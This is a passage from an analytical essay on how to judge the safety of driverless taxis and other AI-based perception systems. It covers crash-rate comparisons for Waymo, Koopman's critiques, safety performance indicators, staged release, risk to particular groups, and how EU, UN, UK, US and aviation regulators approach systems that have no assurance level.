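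2. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's vehicles with the lower figure would make its cars look almost twice as bad.
3. They include only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates.
4. They adjust for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police, which raises the human rate by almost half. They make no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbags.
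5. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes.

The last two steps can make the human benchmark much higher, so an independent check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, published one in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) narrowed 1,692 federal crash records from several companies to 736 separate crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They found that a reasonable person would possibly have reported 159 of the crashes, 64 of which involved a driverless Waymo.

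Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Its crash rate was 68 per cent lower, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower. Waymo had only one crash involving pedestrians and three involving cyclists, which were too few to draw conclusions about either group.

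The IIHS result for injuries is almost identical to Waymo's 82 per cent, but the two results use very different human crash rates as benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS rate is 1.27. The IIHS did not adjust for unreported crashes, and it used the whole urban area, including the suburbs. When counting Waymo's crashes, it also left out some minor injuries that Waymo's own method includes.

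Even a comparison that uses the less favourable figure from each study puts Waymo's overall rate, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 55 per cent below the lower human rate of 1.49. The choice of method therefore heavily affects the size of the improvement but not its direction.

Insurance claims provide a third comparison. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare third-party liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes the benchmark as calibrated by zip code. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. Compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference. Claims data avoid the problem of crashes that are not reported to the police, and they take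 some account of who was to blame. But the comparison covers less than a tenth of the miles Waymo has now driven.

### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have had roughly six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

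Waymo's cars have been in at least one fatal crash. On 19 January 2025, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit the line of stopped cars. The crash killed a person in another car, which was pushed into the Waymo. According to *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026), this crash makes up a third of the statistical case that Waymos are more dangerous than New York's professional ride-hail drivers, so the case seems to rest on three crashes.

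The comparison depends heavily on a small number of fatal crashes. With one fatal crash, the 95 per cent upper limit on Waymo's rate is 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is below the human rate. With two crashes the limit would be 2.3, and with three it would be 2.9, so the record would no longer show that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate. A single crash that no driver could have avoided might therefore change the result.

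In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman warns that "no fatal crashes" and "no at-fault fatal crashes" are quite different claims. Anyone who excludes crashes where Waymo was not at fault must also exclude crashes where human drivers were not at fault, which lowers the benchmark for comparison.

Serious injuries are also an unreliable basis for inferring deaths. In the human data, roughly one in ten crashes with a serious injury or worse is fatal. Waymo has had three crashes of this severity, presumably including the one in San Francisco, so its share could be a third or more. Three crashes are too few to show whether its share differs from the human one. Humans have 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and demonstrating a tenfold reduction from that rate would take about 1.4 billion miles without a fatal crash, five times what Waymo has driven.

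### Other fleets

No comparable analysis exists for other American operators because, as Axios explains in *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), only Waymo shares its mileage. The IIHS counted 50 crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox that people might have reported to the police, but without mileage these counts can't be used to judge safety. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies. This method can show that relatively few of a driverless car's crashes happen at junctions, but not how often the car crashes.

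*More On Robotaxis* (2026) puts Tesla's driverless mileage at only about 380,000 miles without supervision. Human drivers would have had about 0.6 injury crashes over that distance, so even a record with no injury crashes would be weak evidence of safety. If there had been no deaths, the upper confidence limit on the death rate would be about 790 per 100 million miles, some 700 times the American average.

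Tesla's cars have driven further in Austin with human monitors. *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026) quotes a report that they crash four times as often as human drivers. This is worrying if it is right, but such comparisons often count every minor contact by an automated car but only the more serious human crashes. The IIHS judged that people would not have reported 78 per cent of the automated vehicles' crashes.

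Chinese operators such as Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide do not have to report crashes in China to NHTSA, so the American data cannot be used to assess their services there.

### Koopman's objections

In September 2026 Philip Koopman published a guide to the limits of claims that driverless taxis are safer than human drivers. The Center for Auto Safety (2026), an American consumer group, summarised his objections in its notes to a podcast episode with him.

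Koopman objects that the studies ignore software changes and so use miles driven by old versions to support claims about new ones. Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent, and that dividing them by version would leave too few miles per version for reliable statistics. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes has also been stable, at 80 per cent after 7.1 million miles and 82 per cent after 271.3 million. A typical version is therefore unlikely to be much worse than its predecessors, but one bad version that ran for a few weeks would barely affect the total.

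The safety record of driverless cars also reflects the work of remote staff. Koopman argues in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that what matters is whether a remote person's decision can harm road users, not whether that person has a steering wheel. Waymo answers that remote assistance has always been part of its design, and that an outside audit found its programme consistent with industry practice. Waymo's statistics are a fair measure of the whole service, including the assistants, but they do not show how safe the software would be without assistants, or with each one responsible for ten times as many cars.

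A crash involving an empty car is less likely to injure someone because nobody is inside that car to be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Of those 31 crashes, 19 per cent caused or may have caused an injury, compared with 45 per cent when the Waymo was occupied. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger, based on the state's data for the third quarter of 2026.

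Waymo's best reply is that crashes in which an airbag opened fell by the same 82 per cent as crashes with injuries, and airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car. A stricter test would count only miles with a passenger. If half of Waymo's miles were empty everywhere it operates, its rate would double to about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, still 64 per cent below its benchmark for human drivers.

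The effect of extra traffic is harder to judge because it depends on what the rides replace. If Waymo's cars replace human driving and have 18 per cent of the human injury rate, they could drive more than five miles for each human mile they replace before injuries rose. A ride that replaces a train journey adds road risk from the first mile. Waymo is therefore wrong to argue that it would have to increase total driving by over 80 per cent to cause more crashes overall.

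Koopman also considers the human baselines weak, especially those that use data from the pandemic, when driving was unusual. The IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers in the same years, 2021 to 2024, and still found a large reduction. A more lasting difficulty is that the baselines describe the average driver instead of a careful one. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how far they drive. Waymo's cars are safer than these drivers if they have a third as many injury crashes as the average driver, but not if they have a tenth as many.

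Finally, driverless cars can pass risk to others by stopping or braking unexpectedly. The comparison includes crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo, but not crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data also leave out vehicles that were not touched. It therefore omits a collision between two cars swerving around a stopped Waymo. It also omits the delay if a Waymo blocks an ambulance.

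The crashes that do count show some sign of the problem. In two-vehicle crashes, the IIHS found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often, a reduction that is not statistically significant. Needless braking may explain part of the gap, although a car cannot fully control the driver behind it. The data give no evidence that rear-end crashes are more common with Waymo's cars than with human drivers.

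### Failures that averages hide

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and stopped. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A crash database counts this as one collision with a serious injury, the same as one in which the car hits somebody and stays stopped. A crash rate therefore could not reveal the most important fault, the car's failure to detect that a person was underneath it.

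Other failures do not count as crashes. When Waymo's cars drove past school buses or into closed freeway lanes, they usually hit nothing. Waymo's benchmark also covers only surface streets, so even a serious freeway crash would not affect the comparison, and the injury rates in the table could be just as low even if California barred the cars from freeways.

The recalls and investigations of 2025 and 2026 are therefore evidence in their own right. According to *Robotaxi Open Letter*, from a drivers' union, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 vehicles in 2025 because its software had led to collisions with road barriers. The recalls of 2026 concerned flooded roads, closed lanes and police hand signals. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For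 Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) reports that NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's Cybercabs in Austin, over compliance with vehicle safety standards rather than their crash rate.

An average can also hide a danger to a small group. Suppose one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair. Of the 93 pedestrian injury crashes expected of human drivers, about 0.09 would involve a wheelchair user. If Waymo's cars hit wheelchair users ten times as often as human drivers do, we would expect about one such crash so far, with a 39 per cent chance of none. The overall reduction of 93 per cent would look the same.

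In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects a new set of problems with every tenfold increase in fleet size, because situations that were once rare become regular events. Waymo points out that at its scale, difficult situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car already happen regularly, and that its crash rates are still low. Both can be right, because a large fleet gains experience with common difficulties while still encountering rarer ones for the first time.

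### Safety performance indicators

Crash statistics reveal a problem only after somebody has been hurt. UL 4600 therefore calls for developers to define safety performance indicators. Each indicator tests one of the smaller claims in the safety case and has a threshold. If the measured rate exceeds the threshold, the claim is false, even if no crash has happened.

The thresholds in this table are invented, but they show how indicators might work for a pedestrian detector.

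| Claim | What the developer counts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The car gives pedestrians enough room | Passes within 1 metre at more than 30 km/h | 1 in 100,000 encounters |
| Perception detects people in time | People in plain view whom the car detected too late to brake gently | 1 in 100,000 encounters |
| The tracker follows each person reliably | Labels that change more than twice in three seconds | 1 in 10,000 encounters |
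| The car does not brake needlessly | Hard stops with nothing in the path | 1 in 10,000 miles |

The third indicator would probably have revealed the Uber car's changing labels long before the 2018 crash. The fourth is necessary because, without it, developers could satisfy the first two by making the car brake needlessly, even for shadows.

Indicators are useful because they track events that are common enough to count. Waymo's fleet drove about 16 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, or about 1.2 million critical encounters a week on the assumptions above. A threshold of one close pass per 100,000 encounters allows 12 a week. If an error doubled the rate, the company would probably notice within a week, but it would expect about 0.04 serious-injury crashes in that time.

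The main weakness is that the car often takes the measurements itself, so if the network never detects a pedestrian, a close pass with that pedestrian will be missing from the log. Developers can partly solve this with a program that traces each detected person back through earlier frames of the recording and counts the frames in which the detector missed them. This finds late detections but not people the car never detected. To find those people, developers need another source, such as human reviewers, a separate lidar analysis or complaints from the public.

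Indicators also do not provide a death rate, because nobody knows how many close passes correspond to one death. Retraining could make close passes rarer without affecting the failures that cause deaths. If an indicator exceeds its threshold, the safety case is wrong somewhere, but the safety case may still contain errors that these measurements have not revealed when every indicator stays below its threshold.

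Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that existing definitions of safety focus on specific identified hazards and assume human supervision. Without a driver, the indicators must also cover a driver's usual duties, such as obeying police officers and making way for fire engines. When an indicator is breached, the response must also go beyond a software patch. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after the company updated the software, which suggests that the first correction did not address the whole cause.

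### Evidence after a software update

Like Littlewood, Chambers would restart the record after every update, even one that changes a single network parameter (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025). Waymo instead pools the miles driven by all versions and assesses each new version separately before release.

A new version's own record can reveal a change in common outcomes more easily than in rare ones. Suppose the version drives 16 million miles in its first month. At Waymo's present rate, the company would expect about 11 crashes with an injury. If it investigates whenever there are 17 or more, it will raise a false alarm in about one month in twenty and detect a doubling of the true rate about 86 per cent of the time. It would expect only 0.2 crashes with a serious injury. Even if that doubled to 0.4, most months would have none, so the company could not detect the change.

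The record can also be evidence about the process that approves new versions. Waymo makes this argument when it describes its crash data as a post-release check on its safety framework. If 30 successive versions have all been good, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of bad ones is about 10 per cent, which is reassuring but far from a strict target. The calculation also assumes that the company could recognise a bad version and that the next update resembles the earlier ones. The second assumption is less safe when an update replaces the whole perception network than when it adjusts how the car approaches a junction.

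Insurers face a similar problem when they price a changed product. They often use credibility weighting, which weights past experience by its relevance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this to driverless cars that move into new operating conditions. An assessor could do the same for software. If each old mile counts as a fifth of a new one, 250 million old miles are worth 50 million, and any limit they support becomes five times looser. The fraction is hard to justify, and a bad choice could lead the assessor to approve a dangerous car, whereas an insurer can correct a bad price the next year.

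A careful developer would therefore release an update in stages. It would first replay recorded crashes and near misses in simulation, then put the new version in a small number of cars with specialists at the wheel. A hundred cars driving 12 hours a day have about 84,000 critical encounters a week, enough to test the indicator for changing labels but not the indicators for rarer events. If the indicators stay within their thresholds, the developer can add more cars and test the rarer events. If one exceeds its threshold, the developer returns every car to the old version. Even the full fleet provides too little evidence about serious injuries and deaths under one version, so the developer still has to argue from the design and the tests that the update has not made them more likely.

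## Deciding what to do when no assurance level can be reached

Driverless taxis carry passengers every day, although nobody has shown that they dangerously miss pedestrians no more than 3 × 10⁻⁹ times per encounter. Regulators have allowed this without the assurance level that safety engineers would normally demand. Whether the regulators were right depends mainly on what the taxis replace and who bears the risk.

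### What the need for AI proves

Supporters of driverless cars often argue that AI is necessary. Andreas Amoroso, of the car parts maker Continental, argues in Fraunhofer IKS's *On the Safety of A* (2023) that any automated car at Level 4 or above needs at least one AI component. In his view, engineers cannot guarantee that component's safety as they could with earlier technology, because the driving task is so complex and irregular. They can only estimate its safety statistically, and they have to keep doing so until the car leaves service.

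The first step of this argument is too strong. A Level 4 car has to drive itself only within its operating conditions, and a shuttle on a fenced track can do that with a laser scanner and conventional software. AI "must" detect pedestrians on a city street only if nobody knows a conventional way to do it well enough there. Even then, AI is necessary only if somebody wants a car to drive there without a driver. Passengers who want to cross the city can already take a taxi with a human driver.

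A failure is also just as harmful when no other technique could perform the function. Medicines regulators accept more dangerous drugs for fatal diseases that have no other treatment, but they do so because the patient would otherwise die and usually consents. The developer of a driverless taxi would have to justify similar leniency by the harm the taxi prevents, not merely by the lack of another technique.

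### A shortfall and a missing level

If engineers develop a brake controller to ASIL B and then discover that the hazard requires ASIL D, they can look up the additional work in ISO 26262, estimate its cost, and do it.

A pedestrian detector has no such list. Testing may support a claim of 10⁻⁴ dangerous misses per encounter, but that estimate applies to one version of the detector in one city, and no standard converts it into an ASIL. More work may well improve the detector, but an assessor may still be unable to tell by how much.

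An assessor can err by treating a detector without an assurance level as worthless, even for uses where 10⁻⁴ is enough, or by exempting it from numerical targets because the standard does not fit. Britain's nuclear regulators avoid both mistakes by allowing limited credit for any one computer system. An assessor could likewise credit the detector with 10⁻⁴ and ask what else in the design supplies the missing factor of about 30,000.

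### Refusing or redesigning

The simplest option is not to deploy the system. Its supporters put the burden of proof on the developer, who profits from the system and knows most about it. Specialists at a 2024 seminar reported by Troubitsyna and colleagues took a similar position on learned components in general. They wrote that because nobody can fully predict how these components perform, developers can use them only in functions whose failure people would accept. They recommended gaining experience through these low-criticality applications.

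They also warned that a system with a good expected result can still have a wide range of possible results. Suppose one car is certain to cause 59 per cent as many deaths as human drivers. Another has a 90 per cent chance of causing a tenth as many deaths as human drivers and a 10 per cent chance of causing five times as many. Its expected death rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5, which is also 59 per cent of the human rate. A cautious regulator might approve the first car and ask for more data on the second.

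The strongest argument against refusing driverless cars is that human drivers will go on killing people. But the same detector can prevent some of those deaths by triggering emergency braking in a car with a driver. If it misses somebody, the driver may still brake, although drivers who trust such systems pay less attention. Refusing driverless cars therefore gives up any safety advantage they have over well-assisted human drivers, which is smaller than their advantage over today's average driver.

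A developer can instead redesign the task until a conventional guard is enough. This keeps the classical assurance level but gives up part of the function. When the task is narrow, a regulator can set specific requirements, as the European Commission did for automated valet parking. The manufacturer must state the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user the car can detect and react to. Testers then place that object behind a curve, at the top and bottom of a ramp, and in the middle of a parking space.

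Even here, the manufacturer chooses the test object. Tests with a standing child would provide no evidence about how the system responds to a toddler sitting on the ground, so the approval authority has to question the choice. The parking system also cannot drive passengers across a city, however well it works.

### Accepting a new kind of safety case

A developer who insists on the full function can ask the assessor to accept a safety case without a classical assurance level. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs, of the Fraunhofer software engineering institute, support this in an article for KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standard-setting. They consider safety cases the right tool where a technology has too little history for conventional assessment. They also want regulators to specify only the top-level claims, because detailed requirements may not fit the argument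 for a particular product.

Adler and Kläs describe a proposal with two independent lines of argument. One shows that the developer has chosen the most effective combination of safety measures and reduced the risk as far as practicable, taking cost into account. The other gives quantitative evidence that the remaining risk is low enough.

This structure is sensible, but the quantitative argument needs a number that nobody can supply for a pedestrian detector. Without it, the safety case shows only that the developer did everything practicable, and the detector may still miss too many people. Supporters can answer that an argument with a visible gap is better than a certificate with a hidden one, which is true if the assessor is free to reject the argument because of the gap.

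### Releasing because delay costs lives

A developer can also defend releasing a system by arguing that it has a positive risk balance, meaning that it causes less harm overall than the human activity it replaces. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted this criterion in 2017.

In the same year, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation published *The Enemy of Good*, the best-known argument for early release. Their model compares road deaths over time if automated cars are released once they are 10, 75 or 90 per cent safer than the average human driver. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, they ran 500 scenarios, which differed in when the cars arrived, how fast people adopted them and how fast they improved.

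Early release of autonomous vehicles saved more lives in nearly all of the scenarios over 15 years, and in all of them over 30 years. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the difference at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

A much simpler calculation shows where such results come from. Suppose driverless cars would drive a fifth of all American miles as soon as regulators allowed them. Based on 2025 figures, cars that are 10 per cent safer would save about 730 lives a year, and cars that are 75 per cent safer would save about 5,500. Waiting ten years for the better cars would then mean about 7,300 more deaths. If experience on public roads also brought the better cars forward by two years, early release would save another 9,500 lives. Most of the benefit would then come from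 faster learning.

Under other assumptions, waiting would save more lives. If early crashes caused a scandal that later kept the better cars off the road for two years, 11,000 people would die because of the delay, more than the early cars had saved. If the early cars turned out to be 10 per cent more dangerous than human drivers, they would kill an extra 730 people a year.

Showing that a car has a 10 per cent lower death rate than human drivers would take about 22 billion miles by the method Kalra had used with Paddock, some 80 times what Waymo has driven. RAND's press release, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), says that road testing cannot practically prove safety before deployment. The release policy in the model therefore depends on knowledge that the same researchers thought nobody could get in time.

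Injuries are easier to measure than deaths. At the human crash rate that Waymo uses as its benchmark, about 65 million miles would be enough to show a 10 per cent reduction in injury crashes. Waymo has shown a far larger reduction, so the argument for a positive risk balance is much stronger for its cars than it was for any car in 2017. But Waymo gathered that evidence after release, and another company cannot use it to support its own cars. Cruise also put driverless taxis on the streets of San Francisco before any company had such evidence, and it lost its permission to operate.

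### Tying exposure to evidence

Staged release is meant to let a developer learn from operation while limiting the harm from an unsafe car. The developer starts with a few vehicles and adds more only as their safety record improves. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a related strategy of managing failures and recovering from them, which suits new technologies where some "learning by doing" is acceptable. They exclude systems whose failure would be irreversible or have grave consequences for society. A fatal crash is irreversible for the victim, but a regulator can stop a small fleet before it does much more harm.

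Bootstrapping, in which each clean period justifies a longer one, needs prior confidence that perception networks lack. A stricter rule can do without it. Suppose a regulator will accept at most one expected death in each stage, even if the true death rate is as high as the evidence allows. After n miles without a death, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is 3/n deaths per mile. The next stage can then cover m miles, where

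(3/n) × m ≤ 1, so m ≤ n/3.

Total mileage can grow by a third at each stage. A company that starts with a million miles without a death would need about 20 stages to reach the roughly 270 million needed to show parity with human drivers at the 2025 death rate. Few companies would accept such slow growth. Those that expand faster are relying on something besides the record of deaths, such as injury rates or confidence in the design, and should have to explain what it is.

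Seminar participants disagreed about the ethics of removing the safety driver while a company is still collecting evidence. Some argued that a company could not sell a driverless car without showing that it works without a driver. Others thought this was a marketing reason, and that a safety driver should stay in the car while the company is building confidence. The participants also expected manufacturers to try to dismiss a crash as extremely rare, somebody else's fault or already fixed in the next version. The best protection against such excuses is for the regulator to define, before the first stage begins, which events will stop the expansion.

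### Who bears the risk

A passenger chooses a driverless taxi and gets a ride, but a pedestrian crossing in front of it may get no benefit from a taxi they did not choose.

Companies can reply that pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, and that a safer car reduces the risk to everyone. This is a good reply if the car reduces the risk to pedestrians in particular, but a positive risk balance does not guarantee that. Suppose driverless cars replaced all traffic in the United States, doubling pedestrian deaths and halving all other traffic deaths. Total deaths would fall by 23 per cent, from 36,640 to about 28,100 a year, but 6,529 more pedestrians would die each year.

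Troubitsyna and colleagues therefore doubt that a purely statistical average is enough, and say that a definition of "safe enough" should address, among other things, the transfer of risk between groups. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) states that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group. Its draft principle is weaker, because it rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in risk to a group. A company could argue that a small increase in risk for cyclists is proportionate to a large benefit for passengers.

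The stronger version, which requires every group to be at least as safe as before, is the better rule. Under it, nobody has to weigh a passenger's life against a pedestrian's, and the lack of consent matters much less. But a regulator still cannot measure the risk to small groups, such as wheelchair users, from a handful of crashes, so the developer has to test for that risk deliberately.

### When a good average is no excuse

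British health and safety law generally requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In 1949, in a case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway, the Court of Appeal ruled that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Employers cannot defend themselves by showing that they are safer than other employers.

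The test can be demanding even for cars that are already much safer than human drivers. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis drives 150 million miles a year and is ten times safer than the average American driver, which means about 0.17 deaths a year. An additional sensor would cost £500 per car, last five years and halve the deaths. Over five years, the company would spend £1.5 million to prevent about 0.4 deaths, or £3.6 million for each death prevented. British transport economists value preventing a death at roughly £2 million. A cost less than twice the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate, so the company should fit the sensor.

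A regulator therefore needs both ALARP and positive risk balance, because a car can pass either test and fail the other. A car with a positive balance fails ALARP if its maker ignored a cheap improvement. A car can also pass ALARP with a negative balance, if its maker has done everything practicable and it is still less safe than a human driver.

Negligence is also judged by the particular failure. A surgeon who has saved hundreds of patients is still liable for carelessly injuring one. Suppose a company knows that its detector often misses wheelchair users at dusk and has a correction ready, but delays it for three months to avoid disrupting the service. If one of its cars then hits a wheelchair user, the fleet's average safety record does not justify the delay. Troubitsyna and colleagues note that an average leaves out negligent driving, among other things, and they expect manufacturers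 to deal with any specific risk they identify.

Liability for individual failures would not necessarily keep life-saving cars off the road, though developers fear it will. Negligence requires unreasonable conduct, and failing to detect a pedestrian does not always prove it. A company can also pay damages for one crash and continue to operate. If its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers, insuring them should cost less.

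### What road law uses instead of an assurance level

None of the main legal systems for driverless cars requires the perception network to meet an ASIL or any other assurance level. The table shows what each uses instead.

| Law | What takes the place of an assurance level | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Scenario tests, an audit, and a risk criterion that the manufacturer sets and defends | In force, with a limit on numbers except for valet parking |
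| UN Regulation No. 185 | A safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service | Passed in June; cannot take effect before 2027 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Principles of behaviour, judged against a careful and competent driver | Principles still in draft |
| US federal law | The manufacturer's own certification of the vehicle's equipment, with recalls afterwards | In force |

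In the European Union, an authority has to approve the automated driving system before sale. The approval follows a 2022 regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU)*, and according to its recitals, the assessment relies heavily on traffic scenarios. These test the system in known situations, and the manufacturer's criterion is supposed to cover the rest. The regulation suggests a criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

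The EU also limits exposure by letting a manufacturer register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type each year under its small-series scheme. If each drove 50,000 miles a year at the average American death rate, one year's registered vehicles would cause about 0.8 deaths a year. The Commission had planned to adopt rules for unlimited production by July 2024, but its amendment of March 2026 lifted the limit only for valet parking. The cap limits exposure like a stage in a staged release, but a taxi manufacturer cannot move to the next stage, however good its evidence is.

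In June 2026, governments at the United Nations approved two parallel texts on automated driving. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a global technical regulation is for a wider group that includes the United States. Manufacturers have to combine simulation, track tests and real driving, because regulators accept no single method as sufficient (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. China's representative described a national regulation that adds more detailed provisions to the draft.

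Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this "safety assurance" approach with explicit performance metrics. The term "assurance" overstates what the rules provide. They require a manufacturer to argue that its car is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, but they give the authority no number to check that argument against.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. The Department for Transport rejected a numerical target because small trials would not produce enough data, crash records are unreliable in some areas, and results would arrive too late for a decision on authorisation. It instead drafted ten principles, such as responding to hazards proactively and interacting safely with emergency services.

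The department reasons that vehicles that each behave like a careful and competent driver will collectively be as safe as those drivers. For a neural network, this is the weakest step in the argument. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 has a 98 per cent chance of detecting all 200 pedestrians in a test. Examiners can trust a short driving test for people because an attentive person who recognises 200 pedestrians will almost certainly recognise the next one. The Act partly compensates by requiring the government to report every year on the vehicles' performance.

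Little of this applies yet. Lightwood (2026) told MPs in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government plans to put the principles before Parliament in 2027, and the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) gives late 2027 as the date for the full framework. A separate permit scheme has allowed driverless passenger trials since 15 May 2026. But when Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in September, they used ordinary private hire licences, which require a driver in the seat. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London by then.

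American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, but not software's ability to recognise a pedestrian. A driverless taxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals may therefore need no federal permission. A vehicle designed without them needs an exemption, which Amazon's Zoox obtained in the summer of 2026. The Tesla Cybercabs that NHTSA is investigating in Austin did not go through the exemption process, according to Bode.

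In the exemption process, regulators thus examine the missing steering wheel more closely than the perception network that replaces the driver. Federal regulators control the network mostly after release, through crash reports and recalls, though states can require their own permits. The UN vote did not change this because, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains, each country decides through its own process whether to adopt the text, and must give the UN forum its reasons if it cannot.

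### Why aviation refuses what roads allow

Aviation regulators start from the assurance level the function requires. EASA excludes neural networks from functions at DAL A or B, even where a network might prevent accidents.

Regulators are stricter with airliners than with driverless cars, which is better explained by how much safer flying already is than by regulators valuing airline passengers more highly than pedestrians. Human drivers kill more than 36,000 people a year in the United States, so a driverless car with a modest safety case can still have a good chance of reducing deaths. Airliners have roughly one fatal accident in several million flights, so a new component with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight would add many more accidents than it could prevent. The principle that a new system should not make people less safe therefore allows cautious release on the roads but not in the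 air.

The public's current tolerance of road deaths does not justify keeping the standard low. As cars with drivers become safer, driverless cars will also have to become safer to keep a positive risk balance. Regulators who compare driverless cars with a fixed historical average would miss this change.

### A decision procedure

An assessor can combine these arguments into a sequence of decisions.

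1. **Define the function and its alternatives.** Establish what people actually need, and whether a person or a conventional system can provide it.
2. **Calculate the gap.** Set the tolerable failure rate and divide the rate that the evidence supports by it. Record whether any standard offers a way to close the gap.
3. **Redesign first.** Use conventional guards, slower speeds or a human role wherever they remove a hazard. Continue only with the hazards that remain.
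4. **Compare harm group by group.** Refuse if any group is likely to be less safe than it is now.
5. **Fix known faults.** Require every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate, even if the overall comparison is favourable.
6. **Limit the worst case.** Calculate how many people could die in the next stage if the system is as bad as the evidence allows. Refuse if that number is unacceptable.
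7. **Set the stopping rules in advance.** Name the events that will halt expansion or withdraw the system, and give the decision to somebody outside the company.

Refusal at any step can be temporary, since a developer may return with a different design or better evidence.

### A driverless taxi

Suppose a new company wants to run driverless taxis in a city at up to 50 km/h. Human taxi drivers already provide the service, so the company has to justify its taxis by better safety or wider access. Its detector misses the pedestrian target by a factor of about 30,000, and no standard offers a way to close the gap. Radar braking and lower speeds near schools would reduce the hazard, but most of it would remain.

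The company also has no driverless record to use when comparing harm. Miles driven with a specialist at the wheel can show that a car is unsafe, but not that it would be safe alone, because the specialist prevents some crashes. The assessor therefore has to judge from tests, simulations and near misses whether the car is likely to be safer than human drivers for each group, and the specialists stay in the cars if that is doubtful.

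If the answer is favourable, a small fleet can limit the worst case. A hundred taxis would drive about 5 million miles a year. Even if they were ten times as dangerous as the average driver, they would cause about 0.55 deaths a year, and a regulator would probably notice the excess injuries much sooner. If the taxis had no more than five injury crashes in their first 7 million miles, which would take about 17 months, the company could claim with 95 per cent confidence that their injury-crash rate was below the lower human benchmark of 1.49 per million miles.

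The result is a conditional licence without an assurance level. It is defensible only if the regulator can withdraw it in practice, as California did when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023. The licence should also cover only what the evidence covers, so a good record on surface streets does not justify extending it to freeways or a good record in one company's cars to another company's.

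### An AI landing system for airliners

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use a neural network to find the runway with a camera and guide an airliner to touchdown. Airliners have landed automatically for decades by following radio beams from the ground, so the network would be needed only at airports without suitable equipment, where pilots can land by eye.

British certifiers in the 1960s set a limit of about one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings. Showing by testing that a network meets this limit would take 30 million landings without a fatal error, about as many flights as all the world's airlines make in nine months. If testing supported only a rate of one dangerous error in 100,000 landings, that rate would be a hundred times the limit.

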